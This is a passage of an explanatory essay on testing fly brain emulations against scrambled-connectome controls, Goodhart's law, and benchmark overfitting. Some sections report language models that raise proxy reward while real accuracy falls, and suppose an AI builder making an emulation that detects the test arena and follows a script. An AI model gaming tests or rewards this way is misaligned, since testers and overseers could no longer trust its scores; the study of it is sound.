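Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the sphinx points to an important control, which is to ask whether a randomly connected brain could produce the same behavior. Designers of a test suite could measure this by running many control models through the tests. If k of n controls of one kind pass, k/n estimates the false pass rate for that kind of wrong brain.

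The estimate needs a fair number of controls. Suppose that 20 go through the suite and all of them fail. The true false pass rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. In general, if none of n controls passes, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 5 percent, and 299 to reach 1 percent.

Testers should count the controls that pass the whole suite rather than multiply the pass rates for separate tests. Suppose three tests each have a pass rate of 20 percent among the controls. If the tests are independent, fewer than 1 percent of the controls will pass all three, but if the same controls pass each time, 20 percent will.

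The result also depends on what is wrong with the controls. Most researchers make them by scrambling a connectome, but a control could also have no brain, with the body's sensors feeding straight into the decoder. It could be a short script like Preserving Hope's, or a recording of the leg commands from an earlier run, played back without sensory input. If any of these controls passes a test, that test hardly measures the brain.

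### How to scramble a connectome

A fully random control keeps the same number of neurons and connections but draws new partners for every connection. This removes much of the real brain's structure, including most of the large differences in how many partners each neuron has. Doing better than such a control is therefore weak evidence that the details of the wiring are right.

A degree-preserving shuffle keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The usual procedure is:

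1. Pick two connections at random, one from neuron A to neuron B and one from C to D.
2. Swap their targets, so that A now connects to D and C connects to B.
3. Cancel the swap if it would duplicate an existing connection or link a neuron to itself.
4. Repeat, ideally several times for every connection in the brain.

A boundary-preserving shuffle makes the same swaps but keeps every connection that starts at a sensory neuron or ends at a neuron that commands movement, so only the brain's interior connections change. In Park's version, about nine in ten of these interior connections ended up different.

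| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it suggests if the real wiring does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | numbers of neurons and connections | the wiring has some useful structure |
| Degree-preserving | also each neuron's numbers of inputs and outputs | it matters which neurons connect to which |
| Boundary-preserving | also all connections from the senses and to the motor side | the interior wiring matters |

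### Conflicting results in 2026

Several groups compared the fly connectome with scrambled versions in 2026, and they reached different conclusions.

The real wiring helped FlyGM, the trained walking controller built by Jin and colleagues. Its advantage over a degree-preserving shuffle of that wiring was larger on sharp turns than on straight walks, so sharp turns would be the more useful test. A fully random network did much worse, with an average angle error of 12 degrees on the easiest straight walk and 125 degrees on the sharpest turn. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because FlyGM had the fly's synapse counts and signs while every connection in the scrambled networks had the same strength. But Jin and colleagues report that FlyGM still did better than the alternatives after they removed its weights.

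The real wiring had an even larger advantage without any training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept the settings that Shiu and colleagues had published and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odor sources behind walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 95 percent of the sources on average, compared with 18 percent for flies whose wiring was scrambled so that each neuron kept its connection counts and signs. A random walk at the same speed reached 7 percent, and a replay of the real network's leg commands with the senses switched off reached 2 percent.

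In other studies the advantage vanished. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a 45,669-neuron model of the fly's visual system to report the direction of a moving edge. At first the connectome seemed much better than a random network, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps, but both networks had started from parameters already trained on the connectome. When Dhiman started both from the same random values, the difference shrank to 0.002, in favor of the random network. In a comparison with five degree-preserving shuffles, the average error was 0.516 for the connectome and 0.517 for the shuffles.

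Dhiman's result shows that an unfair start can create an apparent advantage, but it is weak evidence that the real wiring has no advantage. The networks trained for only five or ten steps. The correct answer is a pair of coordinates on a circle of radius one, so a model that always answers zero has an error of 0.5 if the error is averaged over both coordinates. Perhaps neither network had learned anything yet. The shuffles also left at least two thirds of the original wiring in place, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections and each swap changes two connections.

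In Park's experiment, scrambled brains ended up with higher fitness than the real one, apparently because of the shortcut from smell to movement. To check this explanation, Park added the same shortcut to the real wiring. Fitness rose by 0.44, with an increase in all ten repetitions. An agent earns 0.04 for each bite of nutritious food, so the improvement was equivalent to about eleven bites. The agents also relied much more on smell. Blocking it lowered fitness by 0.15 before the shortcut was added and by 0.99 afterward.

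Park then ruled out the possibility that any disturbance of these connections would help. One set of agents received the shortcut, while another had the same number of connections moved at the edges of the brain without creating a shortcut. The first group gained about 0.6 and the second 0.007. A wrong brain can do a task better than the animal does, so a test suite that awards points for finding food may rank a scrambled brain above a faithful one.

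There was a similar result in vision. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected the fly connectome to a model of the eye and trained the strengths of its connections. The network with the real wiring told circles from stars correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for freely rewired networks. The rewired networks had many more long connections, which spread signals quickly but would take a real animal a lot of resources to grow and maintain. Networks rewired without changing connection lengths scored slightly below the real one.

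Correig-Fraga and colleagues also found that all the networks, real or scrambled, told blue from yellow almost perfectly, so a color test would have excluded none of them. Another task was to judge which of two colors had more dots. Real flies do this better when the numbers are further apart, and so did the real-wiring model, which improved from 64 percent at a ratio of 1.5 to 85 percent at a ratio of 5. The scrambled networks generally improved with the ratio too, so this resemblance to real flies is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring.

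### How the controls are tuned

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set the many parameters that a connectome leaves out. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compares three methods. In the first, a modeler tunes the parameters until the real wiring works, then uses the same values for the scrambled wiring. In the second, the modeler tunes them separately for each wiring. The third method is the same as the second, except that the values must stay within the range that measurements of real flies allow.

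Liu tried all three methods on a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns about odors. Liu trained the model on 60 odors in sequence, some good and some bad, then tested whether it could still tell which were good. One comparison was between the real wiring from the Kenyon cells, which represent odors, to the output neurons and a shuffled version of it. The real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 higher than the shuffled wiring's with the first two methods and 0.09 lower with the third.

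The result depended mainly on one unmeasured number, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. The real-wiring model learned worse as this share rose, while the shuffled models were hardly affected because shuffling had mixed the subtypes' outputs. Tuning the model until it learned therefore favored low shares, but imaging of real flies implies a share of about 44 percent. When Liu tried shares near that figure, the real-wiring model learned adequately in only 1 of 120 parameter settings, while two kinds of shuffled model did so in 34 and 28 percent. Because real flies do learn odors, Liu attributed the failure to something missing from the model rather than to the fly's wiring.

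A test suite would face a very similar problem. The model had the right connectome and could pass a memory test, but only with settings that real flies apparently don't have. Anyone who tuned the model until it passed would have chosen those settings without noticing, and passing would have hidden a fault in the model. Liu's estimate from the third method is based on few parameter settings, although a new set of simulations gave a similar reversal.

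Another comparison in the same model was less fragile. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved memory under all three methods, by between 0.22 and 0.40.

Liu also measured how much the first method favors whichever wiring the modeler tunes on. The trick was to label one scrambled circuit "real", tune on it, and compare it with another scrambled circuit of the same kind. The circuit labeled real won by about 0.016 in the mushroom body and by up to 0.18 in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is heading. If two wirings are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the expected false advantage is

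bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ.

Here σ is how much the scores vary between parameter settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ depends on how strict the modeler is. It is about 0.8 if half of all settings are good enough to keep, and about 1.75 if only a tenth are. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage is 0.04 if half are good enough and 0.09 if a tenth are.

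Controls that run with the emulation's own settings will therefore score lower than they would with their own tuning, and the estimated false pass rate will be too low. The comparison by Minnick and colleagues may have this weakness. Their scrambled network used a synapse strength that Shiu and colleagues had chosen because it worked with the real wiring, so tuning the scrambled network separately might have raised its 18 percent result. To estimate how often a determined builder could get a wrong brain model to pass, each control needs about as much tuning as the emulation received, with the same access to the tests. That could be a lot of work if builders spent years on the emulation.

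### What makes wrong brains fail

How much the interface can learn seems to matter most. The sphinx's decoder could learn to produce any gait, and the worm's brain passed. Minnick and colleagues used two fixed rules instead, and their scrambled network mostly failed. The experiments also differed in the task and in the kind of wrong brain, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat the sphinx experiment with smaller and smaller decoders to see when the worm's brain no longer produces a fly's gait. Until someone does this, it is safest for a suite to limit what the interface may learn and to give the controls the same interface.

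The suite also needs tasks that the controls fail. Color discrimination and straight walking were too easy in the studies above, while sharp turns and searching behind walls were harder for the scrambled brains. Remembering a heading may be harder still. Liu simulated the fly's heading circuit, which has to keep a "bump" of activity in place in the dark. With the real wiring, the bump stayed in place in 42 percent of 400 parameter settings. With two shuffles that changed only part of the circuit, it did so in 10 and 5 percent, and with shuffles of the whole circuit it never did. This fits the third reviewer's guess that the sphinx's success might not extend beyond rhythmic behavior. Training still has to be limited when the tasks are harder. Liu mentions a study by Yad and Nabila in which scrambled heading circuits could hold a heading after each neuron's sensitivity had been trained, although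 not by the same mechanism.

Good tasks should also require the animal to respond to what it senses. Replaying a recording of leg movements can look perfect on an empty floor, but a model has to use its senses to do well when there are obstacles and the food is in a different place on each trial. The replayed leg commands reached only 2 percent of the odor sources.

Scoring matters as much as the choice of task. If the goal is to resemble the animal, an emulated fly that finds food much faster than real flies should lose marks, just as a slow one does. Such a rule could have caught Park's shortcut, which raised fitness from 2.37 to about 2.93. Park's agents were simplified and had no real flies to match, so the size of the effect in a proper emulation is unknown.

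A poorly designed score can also ignore whether a model responds in the right direction. Liu first scored heading circuits by the absolute correlation between the internal bump's movement and the fly's turning, so a circuit that always moved its bump the wrong way could get a perfect score. Among circuits that tracked turns at all, about half of the partly shuffled ones moved the bump the wrong way, compared with 14 percent of those with the real wiring. When Liu took direction into account, the real wiring's lead grew from 0.35 to 0.69 over one partial shuffle and from 0.55 to 0.66 over the other.

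Before putting their network in a body, Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the fly is known. They counted a result only if the signal reached its target in the real wiring but not in the scrambled version. A test suite could adopt this rule directly. One pathway, from a type of visual neuron called LC10a, carried its signal in both versions, so it didn't count. Seven of the 15 met this standard and also did what the researchers had predicted from the living fly.

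### Brains that are nearly right

Scrambled connectomes are wrong in thousands of places. A serious emulation is more likely to have a few important errors, such as the wrong sign for one transmitter or a missing class of electrical synapses. A test suite could reject every scrambled brain and still pass most emulations with errors like these, so the false pass rate measured with scrambled brains may be a poor estimate of the rate for emulations that people would submit.

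The successful simulation by Minnick and colleagues contains two examples. In a real fly, a large neuron called APL inhibits the Kenyon cells, but in the model it excited them because the software that predicts transmitters had got its transmitter wrong. Stimulating DNa02 on one side also made the leg motor neurons on that side fire more, which turned the simulated body away from that side, whereas a living fly turns toward it. Even with these errors, the model could reach 95 percent of the odor sources, five times as many as its scrambled version.

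Liu's mushroom body model shows how a wiring error can go undetected on one task but matter on another. Rewiring the connections that carry odor signals to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference to memory in 99 percent of parameter settings. However, Liu cites research on real flies showing that biased wiring at this stage shapes how some Kenyon cells sort odors into categories, which the memory task didn't test. An emulation with these connections wrong could pass the memory test but fail to treat two food odors as similar.

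Testers could look for this kind of weakness by introducing known errors of increasing size into the best available emulation. They could delete 1, 5 or 20 percent of the synapses, reverse the sign of one cell type, or swap the outputs of two similar types. The smallest error that reliably causes a failure would be the suite's detection limit. No one has reported such a limit for an animal suite, but Park's experiment suggests how to measure one. When 1 percent of the smell receptors' output went straight to the motor side, fitness rose from 2.37 to 2.54, and it kept rising at 3, 5 and 10 percent. A test based on that score could detect the 1 percent change only if its tolerance were less than 0.17, and allowing for variation among real animals may require a larger tolerance.

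Graded controls reveal only errors that somebody thought to introduce, and they can't expose a fault that the emulation shares with all of its controls. If the emulation lacks neuropeptides, for example, its scrambled versions lack them too, so it may outperform them all without coming close to matching the animal. Only measurements from the living animal can reveal such a gap, and only if they include situations in which the missing neuropeptides change what the animal does.

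## Goodhart's law and the arithmetic of a tuned test

Since some wrong brain models pass behavioral tests, a builder who keeps adjusting an emulation until it passes may end up with one of them. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

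*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The measure is a score on a limited set of cases, while the goal also includes performance on all the others. The law is qualitative. How much evidence a pass on a known suite provides depends on how the measure fails and how hard the builder has searched for an emulation that passes.

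### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts anything that scores above a threshold. In a suite of animal tests, the regulator is the tester, the goal is the emulation's general fidelity, and the metric is its score on the suite. The paper distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, which often occur together.

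In the regressional form, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. For example, the highest-scoring of 40 settings for a steering neuron is probably a fairly good one that also happened to fit the particular trials in the suite. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, nevertheless calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score.

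Extremal failures occur when selection favors cases so extreme that the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary fly emulations, those that find food faster may well have better models of the sense of smell, but the very fastest may instead have a direct shortcut from smell to movement, like the scrambled brains in Park's experiment. A tester who had studied only ordinary emulations would have no warning of this.

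Causal failures happen when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help anyone learn. Similarly, training the digital sphinx's decoder improved the gait without improving the brain. *The cyborg fly* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping a fly's connectome fixed and replacing the muscles with other actuators, to find out which behaviors come from the wiring and which come from the mechanics.

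The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. A company that will win a contract if its emulation passes, or an AI builder rewarded for passes, might make an emulation that recognizes the standard test arena and follows a script there. The regulator's own incentives can create the problem even if the agent does not start out hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A large prize for the first mouse emulation to pass a published test suite could have a similar effect.

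The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is reasonable, since noise distorts a measure whether or not anyone is aiming at it. But separating the regressional form from the other three is useful to a tester, because statistics can correct for regressional error. The other three change the relationship between score and fidelity, so a correction based on untuned emulations may no longer apply.

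### What a pass is worth

Let p be the probability that an emulation is faithful before anyone tests it, s the probability that a faithful emulation passes, and r the false pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an emulation is faithful, given that it passed, is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × r).

Suppose builders submit 1,000 emulations, of which 100 are faithful, and 95 of those 100 pass. With a false pass rate of 5 percent, 45 of the 900 unfaithful emulations also pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of faithfulness from 10 percent to 95/140, or about 68 percent. If tuning lifts the false pass rate to 80 percent, 720 unfaithful emulations pass, and a pass raises the probability from 10 percent to only 95/815, or about 12 percent.

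The starting figure of 10 percent is an assumption. A tester who began at 50 percent would end at 95 percent in the first case and 54 percent in the second. The ratio s/r does not depend on the starting figure. A pass multiplies the odds that the emulation is faithful by this ratio, which is 19 if the false pass rate is 5 percent and about 1.2 if it is 80 percent.

If every variant of an unfaithful emulation had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k variants passes would be 1 − 0.95^k, which exceeds 80 percent at k = 32. Real variants are not independent, because small changes to one model tend to leave it failing the same tests, so blind retrying would take longer. But a builder who studies each failure could need far fewer attempts.

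Computer programming offers a real example of retrying until the tests pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs for two standard sets of coding tasks, at least 200 times per task in one set and 50 times in the other. Some of the programs that passed the original tests failed on a larger, hidden set of tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

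False passes were more common among weaker models. They also became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and wrong answers were more likely to pass on the tasks that remained. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a false pass as four times as bad as a correct program was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. For some models and weightings, it was best not to try at all.

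The same reasoning probably applies to emulations. A team that passes a suite on its third attempt is more likely to understand the animal than a team that passes on its 300th. A tester who knows only that both emulations passed can't tell these cases apart, so the result should include the number of attempts.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A builder who picks the highest-scoring variant gets some fidelity and some luck. To see how much of each, let a variant's score be

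S = F + E,

where F is its fidelity and E is an error specific to the suite, such as an interface setting that happens to suit the tested odors. Assume that F and E are independent and normally distributed. Because they are independent, the covariance of F with S is just var(F), while the variance of S is var(F) + var(E). With normal distributions, the expected value of F rises in a straight line with S, and the slope of the line is the covariance divided by the variance of S. If a variant scores s, its expected fidelity is therefore

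mean(F) + (s − mean(S)) × var(F) / (var(F) + var(E)).

A fixed share of the amount by which a score exceeds the average comes from fidelity, and the rest comes from error. Gao and colleagues use the same formula to describe regressional failures.

The table gives expected values for the best-scoring variant, with both averages set to zero and var(F) set to 1. In the middle columns, var(E) is also 1, so fidelity makes up half of the excess. In the last two columns, var(E) is 9, so fidelity makes up one tenth of it.

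| Variants tried | Best score, var(E) = 1 | Its fidelity | Best score, var(E) = 9 | Its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With equal variances, trying 10,000 variants instead of 100 raises the score by 1.9 and fidelity by about 0.9, so harder selection still improves the emulation, but only about half as much as it raises the score. A tester who knows the two variances can discount the score to correct for this, but a variant with a high score can still fall short of a required fidelity. If a human emulation needed a fidelity of 4, a variant that scores 5.4 would have only about a 3 percent chance of reaching it.

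The result is much worse if tuning changes only E. Suppose a team fixes its brain model and tries 10,000 interfaces. Every variant has the same brain, so var(F) within the search is zero, and picking the best variant raises the score without making the brain any more faithful. The right-hand columns of the table show a milder version, in which the brain varies a little and the interface a lot. A flexible interface is therefore doubly harmful, because it raises scores and reduces the share of each gain that comes from the brain.

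### When errors have heavy tails

In a normal distribution, very large values are extremely rare. In heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of city sizes or financial market losses, extreme values are rare but not negligible. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting cases whose score, the sum of true value and independent error, exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected cases returns to what it was without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, that average keeps growing.

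An emulation's fidelity has an upper limit, because an emulation can't be more faithful than perfect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed cases with a similarly limited goal, one that lies between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal one, selection improves the goal up to a point, after which higher scores make no difference. They call this the weak form of the law. If the error follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the goal rises at first and then falls sharply, so that among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. They call this the strong form.

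They also give a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That means keeping at least the top 49 percent at a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A builder who keeps the best of 10,000 variants is selecting the top 0.01 percent.

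A suite's errors could plausibly have heavy tails. Most settings of an interface would help a bad brain model only a little, but a rare one might solve nearly the whole suite, as the sphinx's decoder did for walking. Nobody has measured the distribution for an animal suite. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of people, and found that the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. Someone could run a similar check on a fly suite by scoring a few thousand variants on the suite and on fresh tests, then plotting the differences.

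These results mostly assume that error and fidelity are independent, which they may not be. A team that lacks a good brain model has more reason to work on the interface, so the least faithful emulations could have the largest errors in their favor. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal (here, fidelity) and the error have light tails. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error's tail can vary with the goal, the damage can be unlimited, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

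### Experiments with imperfect measures

Nobody has published a curve of suite score against fidelity for an animal emulation. The closest experiments use language models, which developers often train against an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. In the classic 2022 study, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

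One method of optimization was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best, which is just what a builder does by keeping the best of n variants. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d measure how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score then followed the curve

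d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns gradually from the proxy's rewards, the curve was d × (a − b × log d).

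Independent normal noise can't produce this decline, because the expected true value would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal failures. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Proxies trained on more data led to better gold scores and less over-optimization. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimization worse. This is mildly reassuring about more capable builders, although none of the models could deliberately deceive the proxy.

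Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to training methods that have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a setup closer to a test suite, in which one AI judge graded a model's answers during training against a fixed list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one also graded the model on a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

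Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of the list at every step, so that no criterion was always rewarded. With about half the criteria missing, the largest model's late score on the science questions averaged 57.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent with a fixed list. The model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The scores on the training questions hardly differed, at 95.7 and 94.8 percent, so a tester who saw only those would have missed the seven-point gap on the science questions.

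The decline can also start almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions raised its proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger set of held-out questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

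*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws on an analysis by Khalaf and others in which true quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover as optimization increases. The outcome depends on whether the measure's errors favor the variants that the search produces. If a fly suite gave every emulation ten points too many, all its scores would be wrong, but the best emulation would still rank first.

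In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 pairwise comparisons of answers. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The square root of the logarithm increases by only about 40 percent over that 500-fold range.

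Their theory also implies that the data limit how much search is useful. When someone keeps the best of n answers, the largest useful n grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues liken this to picking the largest of many independent normal variables from noisy comparisons, which is close to the model of S, F and E above. If animal suites behave similarly, a suite with a few hundred independent measurements could guide a choice among hundreds of variants but not among millions.

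Brain modeling provides further evidence. Neuroscientists have long used image-recognition networks as models of the monkey's visual system, partly because networks that recognized objects better also predicted its neurons' responses better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. The match improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched the neurons less well. A 2023 network that beat humans at the task matched them no better than a small network from 2019.

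*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found the same tendency with another measure of similarity. Across 43 networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to monkey visual cortex was −0.70.

One likely reason is that the networks use different cues from people. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognize the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other features, such as backgrounds and textures. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the networks matched the neurons better.

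These networks are not emulations, and most of their builders wanted them to recognize objects, not to copy a brain. Their scores also rose when they outperformed humans, whereas a good suite of animal tests would penalize an emulation for outperforming the animal. The lesson for emulation is therefore narrower, but it still matters that a behavioral score stopped being a good guide to the brain after years of effort to raise it.

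### When a known suite keeps its value

A pass on a known suite can still be good evidence if the builder has done little to tune the model to it. Minnick and colleagues, for example, left the brain model's published settings unchanged, so they can't have tuned those settings to their odor task. Some wrong models would pass even without tuning, but light tuning keeps the false pass rate close to the one that testers measured with untuned controls.

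It can be hard to tell how much search has taken place. If 100 laboratories each submit one emulation and only the best becomes famous, it was selected from 100 candidates even though no laboratory tuned anything. Restricting what builders may change helps more than restricting the number of attempts, because 1,000 settings of one global parameter usually give builders fewer ways to cheat than ten freely trained decoders.

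A suite also stays more useful if faking a pass takes more work than building a faithful emulation. Consider a test of odor learning that uses 100 odors, any two of which the tester may pair. Writing a separate rule for each of the 4,950 pairs would be tedious, while an emulation that can learn would handle them all. But a builder could still add a generic learning rule of a few lines that has nothing to do with the fly's brain. To catch this, the suite should also test for the fly's quirks, such as which odors it confuses and how quickly it forgets them. A builder would have to add each quirk to a generic rule separately, whereas a faithful model should reproduce most of them without extra work.

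Broad coverage reduces error by averaging it. Suppose the suite covers m areas of behavior, and its error consists of a part with variance v that is independent in each area and a part with variance c that all areas share. The error in the average score then has variance

c + v/m.

If var(F) and v are both 1 and c is zero, going from one area to ten raises the share of the score that is fidelity from 50 to 91 percent. But if c is 0.25, the share stays below 80 percent however many areas the suite covers. An interface that makes every movement look natural would contribute to c, because it helps in every area.

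### Could a suite be so broad that passing is fidelity?

One can reasonably argue that enough tests would solve the problem. A suite that included every situation would leave no untested ones to get wrong. A builder facing thousands of varied tests might also find it easier to copy the animal's mechanism than to patch each failure.

In the limit, this is correct for behavior. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and others that, leaving aside trivial cases, a measure nobody can exploit, however hard they optimize, must rank all possible options in the same order as the true goal. A test suite would therefore have to rank every emulation that anyone could build in order of fidelity. The requirement is less strict if builders can reach only some of these emulations, which is another reason to limit what they may change.

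No real suite could come near the limit. Suppose a situation has just 20 features that can be present or absent, such as light, wind, hunger and the smell of a predator. Those features make 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years. With 30 features, it would take about 2,000 years. Testers would also need to compare the emulation with several real animals in each situation, because individuals differ. The count also leaves out what happened to an animal before the test, which affects its behavior.

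The argument that copying the mechanism is easier is more plausible, but image-recognition networks are evidence against it. ImageNet's pictures are very varied, yet networks trained on them still learned to recognize them in ways that differ from the brain's. A wide range of examples of one task may therefore not be enough to force a builder toward the animal's mechanism. Broader test suites do help. In the coding experiments, the larger sets of tests exposed many faulty programs that had passed the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that any program that passed the larger set was correct, but that assumption is less safe for an emulated fly, which has a much wider range of relevant behavior than a short program.

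A model could match the fly's behavior in every situation and still have different internal dynamics. It would then be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation, and its success would be poor evidence that the same method will work on a mouse.

A suite doesn't need to include every situation if it samples them fairly. Agreement with the animal in 300 situations drawn at random would imply agreement in about 99 percent of the pool, at the usual level of confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the control models. This holds only if the builder did not tune the emulation to those 300. If the builder knew them in advance, the emulation could pass all 300 and fail almost everywhere else. Hiding the situations makes the calculation valid again, at least until the builder has used the results several times to adjust the model.

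## What happened to public benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have competed on public tests for decades, often with thousands of attempts at the same one, which has left a good record of how years of tuning affect scores. Rankings on some famous benchmarks have held up almost intact, while scores on others now provide little information about particular models. The outcome depends largely on how the test influenced the model. Test items can leak into the training data, developers can pick the best of many variants or tune to the test's format, and a model can exploit flaws in the scoring.

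### Benchmarks that held up

ImageNet was an obvious place to look for overfitting, because researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photos from the same website and period and paid workers to label them under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

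Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 percent.

Tuning to the old pictures was one possible cause. Another was that the new pictures were harder. (Chance could explain only about one point.) To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models are the product of more tuning on the old pictures, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, accuracy closely followed the line

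new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so each point gained on the old pictures was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. The ranking also barely changed. The model in first place came third, the model in fourth place came first, and the model in 21st place stayed there. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and found that they could almost exactly recover the original scores by using only the easiest of the pictures they had collected.

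Contests on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle randomly splits each contest's test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Neither part should be harder, so a gap between the two scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, public and private scores nearly matched in all but one, which had not been split properly at random. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps in the most popular contests were about one percentage point.

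Individual contestants did sometimes overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants. One team led the public ranking after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth. On a search benchmark described in *MS MARCO* (2021), the system with the best public score came third or fourth on average on private queries, depending on the measure. There were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so some of the drop was probably noise.

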